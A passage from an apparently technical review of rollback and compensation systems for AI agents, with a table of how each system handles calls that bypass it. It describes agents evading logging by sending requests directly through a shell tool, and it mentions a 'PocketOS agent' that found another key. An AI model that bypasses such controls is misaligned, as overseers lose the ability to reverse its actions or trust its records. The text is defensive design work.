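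The other systems also need an extra check. RAC lets users prompt a model to look for mistakes in completed calls, but the reported experiments don't measure how many it finds. SagaLLM's validation agents look for broken constraints, and they would need a record of whose complaint started the task. Zhu and colleagues' controller works towards an already approved goal, so if that goal names Ben's order, the controller will complete the wrong task.

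The 57% figure measures how often Atomix recovered when a tool failed, not how often it would have corrected an agent's mistake. To learn that, the shop would need an experiment in which agents make plausible errors that every system accepts, and researchers measure how soon anyone notices and how much can still be reversed.

### Calls that avoid the recovery system

All four systems run in software on the agent's side and don't change the rules of the database or ledger. Like a gateway, each needs complete mediation, because it can only handle calls that pass through it.

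| System | What it relies on | What happens to a call that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | Agents that run the planned steps and log them | The log has no entry, so no compensation runs |
| RAC | An interceptor around the framework's tools | The log has no entry, so no compensation runs |
| Atomix | An adapter for every tool | The effect is immediate, even if it is irreversible |
| Controller of Zhu and colleagues | A complete list of what may have happened | The list may be wrong, and so may a report of success |

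An agent with a shell tool could bypass any of them by sending a request straight to the payment provider. The interceptor might record that the agent ran a shell command, but no single compensating action can undo every shell command. Under RAC's rule, a refund sent this way could count as a call without side effects.

Mohammadi and colleagues place such calls outside Atomix's boundary and recommend giving agents only the tool access they need. Keeping the provider's key in the adapter, as Kodathala suggests for gateways, is stronger because the agent then has to use the route that logs its actions and holds back its emails. This fails if the agent can find another key, as the PocketOS agent did. A waiting period enforced by the hosting company would have applied to that agent's request regardless of which key it used or what its own software had recorded.
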